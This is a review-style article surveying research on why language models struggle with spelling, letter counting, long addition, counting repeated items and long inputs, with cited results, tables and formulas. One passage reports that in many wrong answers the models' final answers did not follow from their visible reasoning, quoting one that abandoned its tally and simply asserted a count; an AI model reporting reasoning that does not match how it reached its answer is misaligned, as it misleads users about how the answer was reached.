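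A researcher who controls the tokenizer can split a word into letters without adding separators. The tokenizer's vocabulary normally includes single letters as well as longer chunks, so the same word can reach the model in either form. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two forms in *Broken Tokens?*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They picked words and word pieces of 5 to 10 letters that the model normally receives as a single token, and asked it how many times the most common letter occurs in each. The model was right 66.5% of the time with the usual tokens and 73.5% with single letters. Its success at inventing phrases for a given acronym also rose, from 49.7% to 57.4%.

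Xu and Ma had made nearly the same change and seen no benefit. The choice of words may explain some of the difference. Splitting a word reveals the most about its letters when the word is normally a single token, and many of Xu and Ma's dictionary words were probably already split into several. Asking how many times a word's most common letter appears also makes "one" the right answer less often. The models also differed, though both teams used one from the Llama 3 family.

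Zheng and colleagues found that splitting all input into single letters can also lower a model's scores. Llama-3.1, which had hardly ever seen ordinary words split this way in training, kept on average 79.4% of its normal score across 20 benchmarks, most of which have nothing to do with spelling. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 90.8%, and OLMo-2-7B only 62.0%. One of the 20 benchmarks, CUTE, consists of spelling and letter-editing tasks. Llama-3.1 dropped from 68.0% to 52.7% on it, even though the same change had helped the model with another kind of letter task.

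Llama-3.1 seems to treat words split into unusual tokens as misspelled. It could repeat a word split into single letters 92% of the time. But when asked which of two words was misspelled, with the other spelled correctly but split into unusual tokens, it was right only 55.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The main weakness of all experiments that change tokens at test time is that they measure the benefit of visible letters minus the harm from unfamiliar input. If visible letters add ten points and unfamiliarity takes away ten, the tester sees no effect and may wrongly conclude that the tokenizer wasn't a problem. A gain is easier to interpret, because the letters must have helped more than the unfamiliar format hurt. The seven-point gain in letter counting may therefore understate the benefit of visible letters.

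Regrouping the digits in a number should show the effect of tokens more clearly, because it makes the input only slightly less familiar to the model. Llama-3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right instead, as 8, 492, 079 and 913. The number of tokens stays the same, and all of them are ordinary tokens for this model. Accuracy on sums and differences of ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%, by far the largest gain in the study.

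### Leaving the input alone

Uzan and Pinter (2026) object in *CHARBENCH* that separators add noise, lengthen the input and make it unlike a model's training text. They left the words unchanged and looked for properties of the words and their tokens that correlate with errors. Their test draws on 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 letters from ordinary text. Seven models, the strongest of them GPT-4o, had to reply with only a number.

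Tokens seemed to matter little when models counted how often a letter occurred in a word, a task on which they averaged 77%. The correlation between a correct answer and the number of tokens in the word was −0.05 on average, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. The correlation was somewhat stronger for word length, at −0.21, and strongest for the true count, at −0.31, so models were more likely to miscount letters that occurred more often. They also tended to undercount.

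Results differed when Uzan and Pinter asked models for the position of a letter's first or last occurrence. Average accuracy was only 44% for the first and 32% for the last. For GPT-4o, the best predictor of an error was now the length of the token containing the letter, with correlations of −0.25 and −0.26. In the weaker models, other factors, such as the letter's position in the word, often mattered more.

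It makes sense that tokens would matter more for finding a letter's position than for counting letters. A count is a sum over tokens, so it requires only the number of r's in each token, such as "berry". Finding the first r also requires the order of the letters inside its token and the length of every token before it. A longer token has more places where the letter could be.

The weak result for counting doesn't rule out the tokenizer as a cause of errors. The models received every word as tokens, so the study only compares letters that are more hidden with letters that are less hidden. Whether a model knows the letters of a token probably also depends on how often that token was spelled out in its training text, which none of these properties measures. A model that tends to guess small numbers would do worse on high counts however the words were tokenized, so the effect of the true count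 may partly reflect that tendency.

In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) found another way to vary the tokens without adding anything to the input. They compared English words with random strings of the same length. Tokenizers pack about 3.2 letters of an English word into each token but only 1.9 letters of a random string, so the letters of a random string are more visible to the model, though the string itself is harder to recognize. Across eight open models, six tasks and several prompts, only 25 of 197 comparisons showed a clear difference, and in 23 of those the models did better on the random strings. Familiar words should have had the advantage, so this is decent evidence that visible letters help, but also that they often make no measurable difference.

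A second analysis in the same paper is less convincing. When models gave the length of an English word without reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. Larni and colleagues attribute this to tokenization, but words with more tokens are usually longer, and longer words are harder anyway. Models also rarely got one-token words wrong, even though they see none of the letters in those words separately. The researchers add that models did better on random strings than on words with the same number of tokens, but those strings were also shorter.

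### Changing tokens during training

Splitting text differently at test time shows how a finished model handles the new tokens, but not what it would have learned by training on them. To find that out, researchers have to train new models, which they can afford to do only at a small scale.

Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, trained about 60 small models on 19 artificial tasks, none of which involved counting. Seven tasks dealt with whole words, such as reversing their order. The other twelve required access to letters, such as removing every r from a sentence or reversing the sentence letter by letter. In most runs, each word was a random string of four, six or eight letters with its own token, and the researchers varied only the string length and vocabulary size.

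The models picked up the word tasks early. Letter skills appeared suddenly and late, and the larger the vocabulary and the longer the tokens, the later they came. Cosma and colleagues found that the number of training steps before this point grew roughly in proportion to

√(V·K)

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and K the number of letters in each. Doubling the vocabulary should then delay letter skills by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. In a model with 45 million parameters, going from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens moved the starting point from 180,000 steps to 260,000, a factor of 1.44. (The threshold was an accuracy of just 0.5%, so these figures mark the beginning of learning and not mastery.)

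One proposed explanation is that people rarely spell words out in writing, so a model has to learn each token's letters separately from scattered hints, and a larger vocabulary means more tokens whose letters it must learn.

The researchers then added a small component that gave the models direct access to the letters in each token, keeping the tasks and tokens the same. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the smallest model began to acquire letter skills after 77,000 steps, whereas it had shown none after 750,000 steps without the component. With this access, vocabulary size also mattered much less. The experiment is closer to a strict intervention test than anything done at test time, because the models had access to the letters from the start of training, so unfamiliar input did not affect the results.

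Increasing the model's size partly made up for not seeing the letters. A model fifteen times larger, without the additional component, learned the letter tasks after 81,000 steps. Hiding the letters therefore slows learning but doesn't prevent it, and a large commercial model may well have learned the spelling of most of its common tokens. However, the standard small model never learned the letter tasks on sentences from Wikipedia with the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Llama 2. Even the largest models in the study had only 150 million parameters, so the results are better evidence of why spelling is hard to learn than of what any current chatbot still lacks.

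In *StochasTok*, Sims, Foster and colleagues (2026) describe tokenization as a key factor behind failures such as the "strawberry" miscount. They report that splitting the same text in varying ways during pretraining gave language models a knowledge of spelling that fixed splits had not. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) varied both the training data and the tokenizer. They trace what models know about letters to side effects of the rules that merge letters into tokens and to links between the form of words and their meaning.

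These results are compatible with Xu and Ma's. A model may have learned little about letters because of its tokenizer, and still gain nothing from single-letter tokens at test time because it has learned to do everything else with larger ones. Xu and Ma showed at most that changing the tokens doesn't fix a trained model. They also rejected the tokenizer as the cause, which their experiment couldn't establish.

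### Newer models, with and without reasoning

The models tested in 2024 have since been superseded, and the biggest change is that models now routinely reason before they answer. *SUBTOKENTEST* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) measured how much this helps on ten practical tasks that depend on single characters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of them and, for the task involving tables, the percentage with properly aligned columns. Of the models listed, only DeepSeek-V3 answers without a separate reasoning phase. OpenAI's o4-mini appears twice, with low and high reasoning settings.

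| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini, low | o4-mini, high | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the final text from a log of keystrokes | 0 | 94 | 95 | 98 | 100 |
| Mask digits in phone, card and ID numbers | 54 | 96 | 86 | 88 | 98 |
| Read diagonal lines on a Gomoku (five-in-a-row) board | 30 | 81 | 42 | 97 | 94 |
| Encode and decode ciphers | 30 | 43 | 14 | 38 | 40 |
| Draw a table with aligned columns | 41 | 24 | 34 | 59 | 36 |

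The two o4-mini columns are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the amount of reasoning. More reasoning helped a great deal on the Gomoku board but hardly at all on keystrokes, where the low setting was already enough. On the keystroke tasks, DeepSeek-V3 used 21 tokens on average, while the reasoning model R1 used 2,102. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to reason did worse on most tasks than the ordinary model it came from. On DNA and protein sequences, its accuracy peaked at around 2,000 tokens of reasoning and then declined.

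Hou and colleagues designed the benchmark to isolate errors that come from tokenization, but they never changed how the text was split into tokens. Reading a game board also requires keeping track of rows and columns, and replaying keystrokes takes many steps in a fixed order. DeepSeek-V3's score of zero on the keystroke log could come from having to do all those steps at once. The benchmark is better evidence that these failures matter in practice than of what causes them.

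Larni and colleagues tested whether Alibaba's Qwen3.5, released in 2026, could give the length of a string. Without reasoning, but with four worked examples in the prompt, the 2-billion-parameter version was correct 69.8% of the time, the 9-billion version 88.0% and the 27-billion version 95.8%. The open models that Xu and Ma tested on word length in 2024, most of them with about 9 billion parameters, scored between 26.0% and 74.6%. The strings and prompts differ, so the comparison is rough, but direct answers seem to have improved a good deal.

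Turning on reasoning no longer guarantees an improvement at this level. It made practically no difference to Google's Gemma4-31B on four tasks it had nearly mastered. It raised Qwen3.6-27B's score on recognizing palindromes from 91.9% to 95.5% when the prompt contained no examples, but lowered it from 95.2% to 88.6% when the prompt contained four, because the model overlooked true palindromes.

Models still have trouble locating characters by position. Larni and colleagues also gave the models texts of 200 to 500 words and asked them to copy out the characters between two numbered positions. With four examples in the prompt, the best score was 6.75%, from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning on. The models in *CHARBENCH* were also worse at locating letters than at counting them, although the length of the texts in Larni and colleagues' test adds a separate difficulty.

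*SyntaxBench* covers only open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and its counting task is to give the length of a string, not the number of r's in it. There is less evidence about the leading closed models. In one of the November 2025 screenshots in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, an extra r and a parenthesis in the "strawberry" question were enough to make Gemini answer wrongly. The screenshots were selected from a few deliberate attempts to trip the models up, so they show that such errors still happened, but not how often.

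## Error patterns as sums and counts get longer

A few screenshots can show that a model still makes a certain mistake, but thousands of wrong answers to the same kind of question can also hint at the cause, because different causes should leave different patterns of error. Researchers can look for these patterns in any released model, since they need only its answers. Long sums are a good place to start because a grader can compare every digit of a wrong answer with the correct answer.

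### Two ways to get a sum wrong

In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google asked six models to add two random numbers of equal length and write only the answer. They gave each model 100 problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% in all six as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits.

Most of the wrong answers are misalignment errors or close-carry errors. In a misalignment error, the model lines up the digits wrongly. For 352 + 146, which is 498, a model that shifts the first number one place to the left adds 3520 and 146 and gets 3666. A close-carry error happens when a column's total just reaches 10 or just falls short of it. In 352 + 146, the tens add up to 9, so nothing carries, and a model that carries anyway starts its answer with 5 instead of 4. In 352 + 148, which is 500, the tens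 add up to 10, including the carry from the units, and a model that misses the carry into the hundreds starts its answer with 4 instead of 5.

Bie and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if its first six digits match the sum they get by shifting one number up to ten places in either direction. A random answer would pass that test about 0.002% of the time. They count an error as a close carry if the first wrong digit from the left is one too high where the column to its right adds up to 9, or one too low where that column adds up to 10. A random wrong digit would meet this test about one time in fifty.

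| Model | Digits per token | Most common shift when misaligned | Errors that are misalignments or close carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 3 places | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 3 places | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | less regular | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 1 place | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 1 place | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 1 place | 55.6% |

Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors came from misaligning the numbers. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct sum and sometimes thousands of digits long.

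When Gemini 2.5 Pro was allowed to run code, it usually wrote a short Python script, and its accuracy held up at all lengths. Its few errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result. To write a working script, the model had to understand the question and copy both numbers correctly, so its errors without code probably arose while it was working out the sum.

### Why GPT-5 does better at every third length

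GPT-5's accuracy falls unevenly. On longer numbers, it is clearly higher when the number of digits is divisible by three. Column addition has no three-digit cycle, but GPT-5's tokenizer, like Llama-3.1's, groups digits in threes from the left. A 60-digit number therefore becomes 20 full tokens, while a 61-digit number also has a short token at the end. GPT-5 seems to make more errors when there is a short token.

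Comparing models supports this explanation. Bie and colleagues searched each model's misalignment rate for regular cycles and found a marked cycle of three in GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but not in the Gemini models or Gemma, which read one digit at a time. For Claude and Gemini, they inferred the tokenizer mainly from how the companies' token counters respond to longer numbers. The typical shift is also one full token, which is three places in GPT-4o and Claude and one place in the Gemini models and Gemma.

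The tokenizer therefore explains when these errors peak and how large the shifts are, but it may not be why models misalign numbers in the first place. The models that read single digits made more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help a model keep its numbers aligned, and that mixing token lengths reduces that benefit. A 60-digit number is 20 tokens for GPT-5 and 60 for Gemini, so Gemini has more positions to track. If OpenAI switched GPT-5 to single-digit tokens, the cycle of three might disappear, but misalignment might become more common.

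### Grouping digits from the right

In an earlier experiment, Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, changed how the digits were grouped. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, after eight worked examples, and used commas to make the tokenizer group the digits from the right. One of their sums is 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, which the tokenizer splits as follows:

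| | Without commas | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Answer | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs in the same positions worked about as well, which suggests the gain didn't depend on people often writing large numbers with commas. The extra passes that additional tokens give the model don't seem to explain it either, because separators that kept the left-hand grouping didn't help, and neither did extra spaces around the plus and equals signs. Zheng and colleagues later found a large gain with Llama-3.1 too, without adding any characters.

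GPT-3.5's errors also followed a regular pattern. On a larger set of 1,300 problems, how the digits were grouped made little difference when the answer had as many digits as the longer of the two numbers. When the answer had more digits than either number, accuracy without commas fell to 8.25%. In nearly all the wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. The number of carries had no clear effect, although carries make sums harder for people.

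The example suggests a reason for the fourth digit. The first tokens of the two numbers, 830 and 352, add up to 1182, or 1183 with the carry from the next pair. The answer's first token holds only three digits, 118, so the 3 from the first pair's sum goes at the start of the second token. With commas, each token of the answer lines up with the pair of tokens being added.

This can't be the whole explanation for GPT-5's cycle of three. Two random numbers of equal length have a sum with an extra digit about 60% of the time, whether they have 59, 60 or 61 digits, so this problem should be equally common at all three lengths. The short token at the end must cause difficulty of its own.

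GPT-3.5 could also regroup the digits itself. When the examples showed it how to repeat the problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the problem already had commas. Writing only the answer with commas helped much less. The model therefore had access to the digits all along, but when it answered directly, it lacked a form of them that it could add reliably. Singh and Strouse found that the effect was much weaker in GPT-4's June 2023 version but grew again in the later GPT-4 Turbo, which they presume to be a smaller model.

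### When each carry can go wrong

For close-carry errors, Bie and colleagues propose a simple model in which each close carry goes wrong with the same small probability p, regardless of what happens at the others. The chance of getting a sum with n close carries right is then

(1 − p)^n

About a fifth of the columns in a random sum involve a close carry, so a 100-digit sum has around 20 of them. If p, the chance of getting each close carry wrong, is 0.02, the model gets 0.98^20, or about 67%, of such sums right. For 25-digit sums with five close carries, it gets about 90% right.

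To test this, the researchers used sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long. They chose p for each language model to match its overall error rate, so only the position of the first error tested the prediction. If errors are independent, the chance of getting exactly i close carries right before the first error is p(1 − p)^i. The results were often close to this, especially for Gemma 3 27B, although several models made fewer errors than expected at the last close carry.

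If errors at each step are independent, accuracy falls as sums get longer even if no single step gets harder. A falling curve is therefore weak evidence of a limit on length. Accuracy could also fall because a single pass has too few steps, the model fails to track its position among the tokens, or training included few long sums. Bie and colleagues didn't vary how much the models reasoned before answering, so their results can't distinguish a single-pass limit from mistakes made while reasoning. A cycle of three in the errors is much more informative because few things other than the tokenizer could produce it.

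The remedies also differ. If the errors are independent, a developer could make long sums far more reliable by reducing the error rate at each carry, without enlarging the context window or adding layers. Lowering that rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise accuracy on sums with 20 close carries from 67% to 96%.

### Noise near the point of carrying

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose a reason why columns adding up to 9 or 10 cause so much trouble. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, 10,000 problems that each required adding three ten-digit numbers. Qwen3 reads one digit at a time, so multi-digit tokens can't be responsible for its errors. For each column, the researchers calculated a quantity that they call the carry potential:

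Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The whole-number part of Φ is the correct carry. For the hundreds column of 352 + 146, Φ is 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98, which is just below 1, so the carry is 0.

Suppose the network has only a noisy estimate of Φ and rounds it down. Wen and colleagues estimated the noise in Qwen3-4B at a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that much noise, a Φ of 0.98 would come out above 1 about a third of the time and produce a false carry. If the tens added up to 5 instead of 9, Φ would be 0.58 and a false carry would almost never happen. The model's off-by-one errors clustered near whole-number values of Φ, and the predicted curve accounted for about 80% of the variation in the error rate.

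The researchers also used probes to read the column sum and the carry from the model's internal state. The digit calculated from these two values was right 86.7% of the time. Replacing the probe's carry with the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while correcting the column sum instead raised it only to 90.5%. The model therefore seems to add the digits within a column well, and to have more trouble with the carry from the column to the right.

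Multiplication errors follow a different pattern. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small models on 16,991 products. For Qwen3.5-2B, a flat line predicted the errors better than the best-fitting noise curve did. When this model got the tens digit wrong, its digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time. Random wrong digits would match about 44% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the correct one. In the leftmost columns of the longest products, most errors were off by one instead.

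Bolton and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.5-2B tracks a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself. Two other Qwen models had a weaker form of the pattern, and Llama 3.2 and Gemma 4 had none. Gemma's tokenizer also splits numbers into single digits, so that alone can't produce the pattern. However, the Llama and Gemma models got fewer than 30% of the products right, and they may have been guessing too often for any pattern to appear. In any case, a pattern found in one model's sums is a poor guide to its products, or to another model's.

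Longer numbers also look different, which can itself cause errors. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) describes a way to separate these errors from arithmetic errors, using small models that read one character at a time. The models learn two-digit sums such as 49+07=056. The first test uses the same range of numbers in a longer format, such as 049+007=0056. The second uses real three-digit sums without a carry into the hundreds, and the third uses sums with one. A model has trouble with the format alone if it fails the first test, and with the arithmetic if it fails only the third.

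### Counting identical items

Counting a row of identical items doesn't require carrying between columns or aligning numbers. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave 205 models sequences such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many a's there were. Unlike the letters in a word, these a's are not merged into larger tokens. The models had no tools and had to reply with a single number. The researchers started with one item and added one at a time. They tested some models separately with reasoning on and off, for a total of 296 measurements.

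They define counting capacity as the length up to which a model usually gives the exact answer. To find it, they consider every possible cut in the record of right and wrong answers, and choose the cut k with the highest value of

ℓ(k) = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

where

- n is the number of lengths tested and k the number up to the cut;
- c₁ and c₂ are the numbers of exact answers before and after the cut;
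- p₁ and p₂ are the shares of exact answers before and after it, with p₁ above one half and p₂ below.

Suppose a model is right at lengths 1 to 10 except for a slip at 6, and wrong at lengths 11 to 20 except for a lucky answer at 13. Its capacity is 10, although its first error came at 6. Using the first error as the measure would be misleading, because in 284 of the 296 measurements the model gave an exact answer at some length beyond its first error.

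The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, from Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. These figures leave out runs that reached the output limit before the model clearly lost count. The median rose from 35 for models released in 2023, of which there were only four, to 56 for those released in 2026. Over the same period, the median context window grew about eightyfold, so running out of room can't explain the errors. Newer models are not always better either, even within one family, as these capacities with reasoning off and on illustrate:

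| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 445 | 404 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36 | at least 72 |

Small differences in the table mean little, since two runs of the same model can differ by 20 to 30%.

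Accuracy drops abruptly once a model reaches its capacity. In repeated runs of Claude Fable 5, it fell from 80% at 313 items to 20% at 345. Across the models that Dai and Fan tested repeatedly, the same drop typically happened over a range about a tenth as long as the capacity. If slips were independent, as in the model of close carries, and each item had the same small chance of throwing off the count, that range would be about twice as long as the capacity. Something about how these models count must therefore change near a particular length, but we can't tell what from the shape of the curve.

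Many of the wrong answers are round numbers or miss the true count by a round amount. In one test, 32 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors past its capacity were exactly 100 too low. To check whether the model was losing the hundred while writing a three-digit number, the researchers asked for the count in words or as digits separated by spaces. About half of the errors in words and nearly three quarters of those in spaced digits were still exactly 100 too low. When they asked only for the last digit, the model was right 233 times out of 240, at lengths of up to 479. It had evidently kept part of the count and lost the hundreds before it wrote the answer. Since this model reasons before answering, it could have lost them in its written reasoning.

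Changing the symbol or the separator can also change the capacity severalfold. Claude Sonnet 5 counted a's up to 89 when they were separated by commas but only up to 19 with section signs (§). Gemini 3.7 Flash's capacity hardly changed, at 351 and 349. Across 16 models and 11 combinations of symbol and separator, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity, measured on a logarithmic scale, and differences between combinations for 6%. The rest came from noise and from combinations affecting some models differently than others. The number of tokens per item explained only about 1% of the variation within a model, so longer token sequences are not the reason the form of the input matters.

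### Why written notes don't help

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off and found a median change in capacity of zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. Several older DeepSeek models had capacities of 10 to 15 without reasoning and at least 70 with it. Sixteen of the runs with reasoning had reached the output limit. Quadrupling the limit for those runs raised the median change to only one item, although ten of them still didn't reach a clear result.

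According to Dai and Fan, reasoning usually doesn't improve counting because the items are identical. A model can write "47 so far", but nothing in the sequence marks the 47th a, so the model can't use the note to find its place again. Most other long tasks provide such markers. To follow a chain of links between words, for example, a model can write down the current word and then look up its link. Claude Sonnet 5, which counted only 89 a's, followed chains of about 300 links. It also kept a running total through 320 additions and subtractions, the most tested. When models tracked four objects through a series of swaps, reasoning helped 12 of 13 models, and the length they could handle rose by a median factor of 4.6.

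One of their own results does not fit this explanation well. A model with a counting capacity of 89 could copy up to 448 items exactly. If it had numbered the items as it copied them, it should have been able to count well past 89. So trouble finding its place in the original can't be the only obstacle, unless numbering the items also makes copying much less reliable.

The models' reasoning suggests what goes wrong when they try this. Dai and Fan classified 697 pieces of reasoning that led to wrong answers. In 247 of them, the model produced its own list or copy and then counted that instead of the original. It stopped at a round number in 125 of these cases and ran past the true end in 96. In 434 of the 697, the final answer didn't follow from the visible steps. Some correct answers also lacked a proper count. One model gave up its tally at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count",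 which was right. However, some companies display only a summary of the reasoning, so the missing steps may be hidden.

The researchers treat counting as the simplest case of what they call task modeling, which is keeping track of a state that changes at every step and that no single token records. They found that models with higher counting capacities could also complete longer tasks in tests by the evaluation group METR, even after controlling for general ability. That correlation is based on only 24 models, and they found it by searching through 66 benchmarks. Their direct test of whether counting and other tasks share a capacity gave mixed results. Claude Sonnet 5's counting capacity fell by a third when it had to follow a chain of links while counting, but most of the other added tasks had no clear effect.

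### The count inside the model

To find out where the count gets lost, Dai and Fan trained probes on six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The models had to answer immediately, and the probes read the count from the internal state at the last token of the question. For sequences within a model's capacity, the best early-layer reading, rounded to a whole number, was correct 69% to 96% of the time. Readings from the last layer were 20 to 50 percentage points less accurate.

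Past the capacity, probe readings from the early layers still rose as the sequence got longer, but in five of the six models they rose at about a third to a half of the earlier rate. In the last layer, the readings fell as the true count rose. At these lengths, no reading was exactly right more than 11% of the time, and the models' own answers were right slightly more often. The early layers still contained a rough indication of the sequence's length. Dai and Fan describe the count as readable but not reaching the answer, which sounds like a use failure, but the probes found no reliable exact count for the models to use.

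The evidence for a use failure is stronger when the counted symbol is mixed with others. The models then gave the exact count only 10% to 48% of the time, even for numbers they handled easily in a uniform row. In three of the six models, a probe recovered the exact count more often than the model gave it. The poor results on mixed sequences also indicate that long runs of identical tokens can't be the only cause of the difficulty.

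A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also edited the internal states. Changing the count that the probe read at the last token almost never changed the answer. Shifting the count at every item in the middle layers moved the answer in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of shift. In those models, the count seems to be spread over the items until the middle layers gather it for the answer. Past the capacity, the same edit had almost no effect.

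The most informative edit replaced the model's internal states for the last 8 to 12 items with those from a sequence of a different length, leaving the text unchanged. If these states encode the running count, the model should continue from the other sequence's count when more items follow. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b continued from exactly that count in 10 of 13 test cases, Gemma 4 26B in 9 of 20 and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. Replacing the states with ones from a sequence of the same length had no effect.

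Dai and Fan then made the same kind of edit while Gemma tracked objects through a series of swaps. When Gemma had to answer immediately, the edit moved 28% to 59% of its answers toward the other sequence's result, compared with 13% to 39% for a dummy edit. When it could reason first, it went back over the written swaps and recovered the correct state in 38 of 39 cases. The text contained everything needed to work out the state again, and each swap was distinct enough to find, unlike a single a in a row of identical a's.

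## Experiments that change the length of the input or the answer

A user might paste in a hundred-page contract and ask about one clause. Models often answer such questions less accurately than when given only the clause, even if the whole contract fits in the context window. The model may not find the clause, or may find it and fail to use it. Similar clauses elsewhere in the contract may interfere. The clause's position, or its distance from the question, may also reduce accuracy on its own.

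Researchers can tell these faults apart by taking a short problem that the model solves, then varying what they add to it and where. They can also vary the length of the answer by using puzzles whose solutions get longer while the rules stay the same.

### Finding the evidence and using it

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split short problems into evidence and a question, then put up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the two. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the evidence was the text of the problem, and the answer options came with the question. In a separate run, the researchers checked whether the model could recite the evidence and the question word for word.

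With 30,000 tokens of essays added to the input, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, the same number as without them, but its accuracy fell by 24.2 percentage points, from 63.2% to 39.0%. Failure to find the problem in the input therefore probably does not explain most of the loss. It still could, because the accuracy test required the model to name an option at once, without reciting the problem first, and a single pass may locate a passage less reliably than copying it token by token.

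The other tasks are harder to interpret. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Llama's accuracy fell by 12.3 points, but its exact recitation also fell by 10.1 points, so a failure to find the text could explain much of the drop. On a task that involved adding three of 50 listed numbers, accuracy fell by 85 points and recitation by 17.

Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with less distracting filler. They first used spaces, and later masked tokens, which the model cannot attend to but which still shift the positions of the text that follows. They also tried putting the spaces before the evidence, so that the evidence stayed next to the question. The table shows how many percentage points Llama lost with 30,000 tokens of each kind of filler.

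| Task | Score without filler | Essays between | Spaces between | Masked tokens between | Spaces before both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 numbers | 96–97% | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| GSM8K | 86–88% | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| MMLU | 63% | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 57% | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |

The researchers conclude that input length alone can lower accuracy. The MMLU results support this best, since the loss stayed near 20 points regardless of the filler's content or position. On the addition task, most of the loss disappeared once the filler was blank and the evidence was next to the question, so distraction and distance must have caused much of it. Masked tokens did more harm than visible spaces on all four tasks, which is puzzling if masking only removes a distraction.

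Some larger closed models hardly declined. With 30,000 spaces between the two parts, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every addition problem right. GPT-4o lost one point on MMLU and seven on GSM8K, while Gemini lost 3.9 points on MMLU and gained 6.2 on GSM8K. The Claude results are omitted here because the paper's table gives identical figures for two unrelated tasks. The researchers didn't test whether the closed models could recite the evidence, because these models sometimes refused. The finding that accuracy falls despite near-perfect recitation therefore comes from only two small open models, Llama and Mistral-7B.

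### Length or filler

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that either spaces or masked tokens measure the effect of length. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, and then asked for the code. With 32,000 tokens of this filler, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly 96% to 99% of the time. When Liu masked the same filler, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%. Masking leaves a long gap in the positions, which never occurs in training, and the gap seems to cause errors that ordinary text of the same length does not.

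Spaces turned out to be harmful too. With about 4,000 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B had these scores on MMLU:

| Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Spaces | 36.0% |

Du and colleagues chose spaces as the least distracting filler, but spaces did by far the most harm here. The losses with masked tokens are real, since Liu reproduced them on MMLU with two other models, but they don't show what length does on its own. Length may still harm reasoning, because Liu's MMLU tests with visible neutral text stopped at about 4,000 tokens, and finding one sentence is easier than solving a problem. A better test would put 30,000 tokens of such text into MMLU problems.

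Liu explains the results by how attention is shared out. Each token gets a score for how well it matches what the model is looking for, and the scores determine the share of attention that the evidence receives:

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(s_j))

Here a* is the evidence's share of the attention, s* is its score, and the s_j are the scores of all the other tokens. Suppose the evidence scores 10 and a thousand other tokens score 0. The evidence then gets 96% of the attention. Adding one rival that also scores 10 cuts its share to 49%. Without the rival, increasing the number of tokens that score 0 to 30,000 would cut it to 42%. The effect of length therefore depends on how far the evidence's score is above the others.

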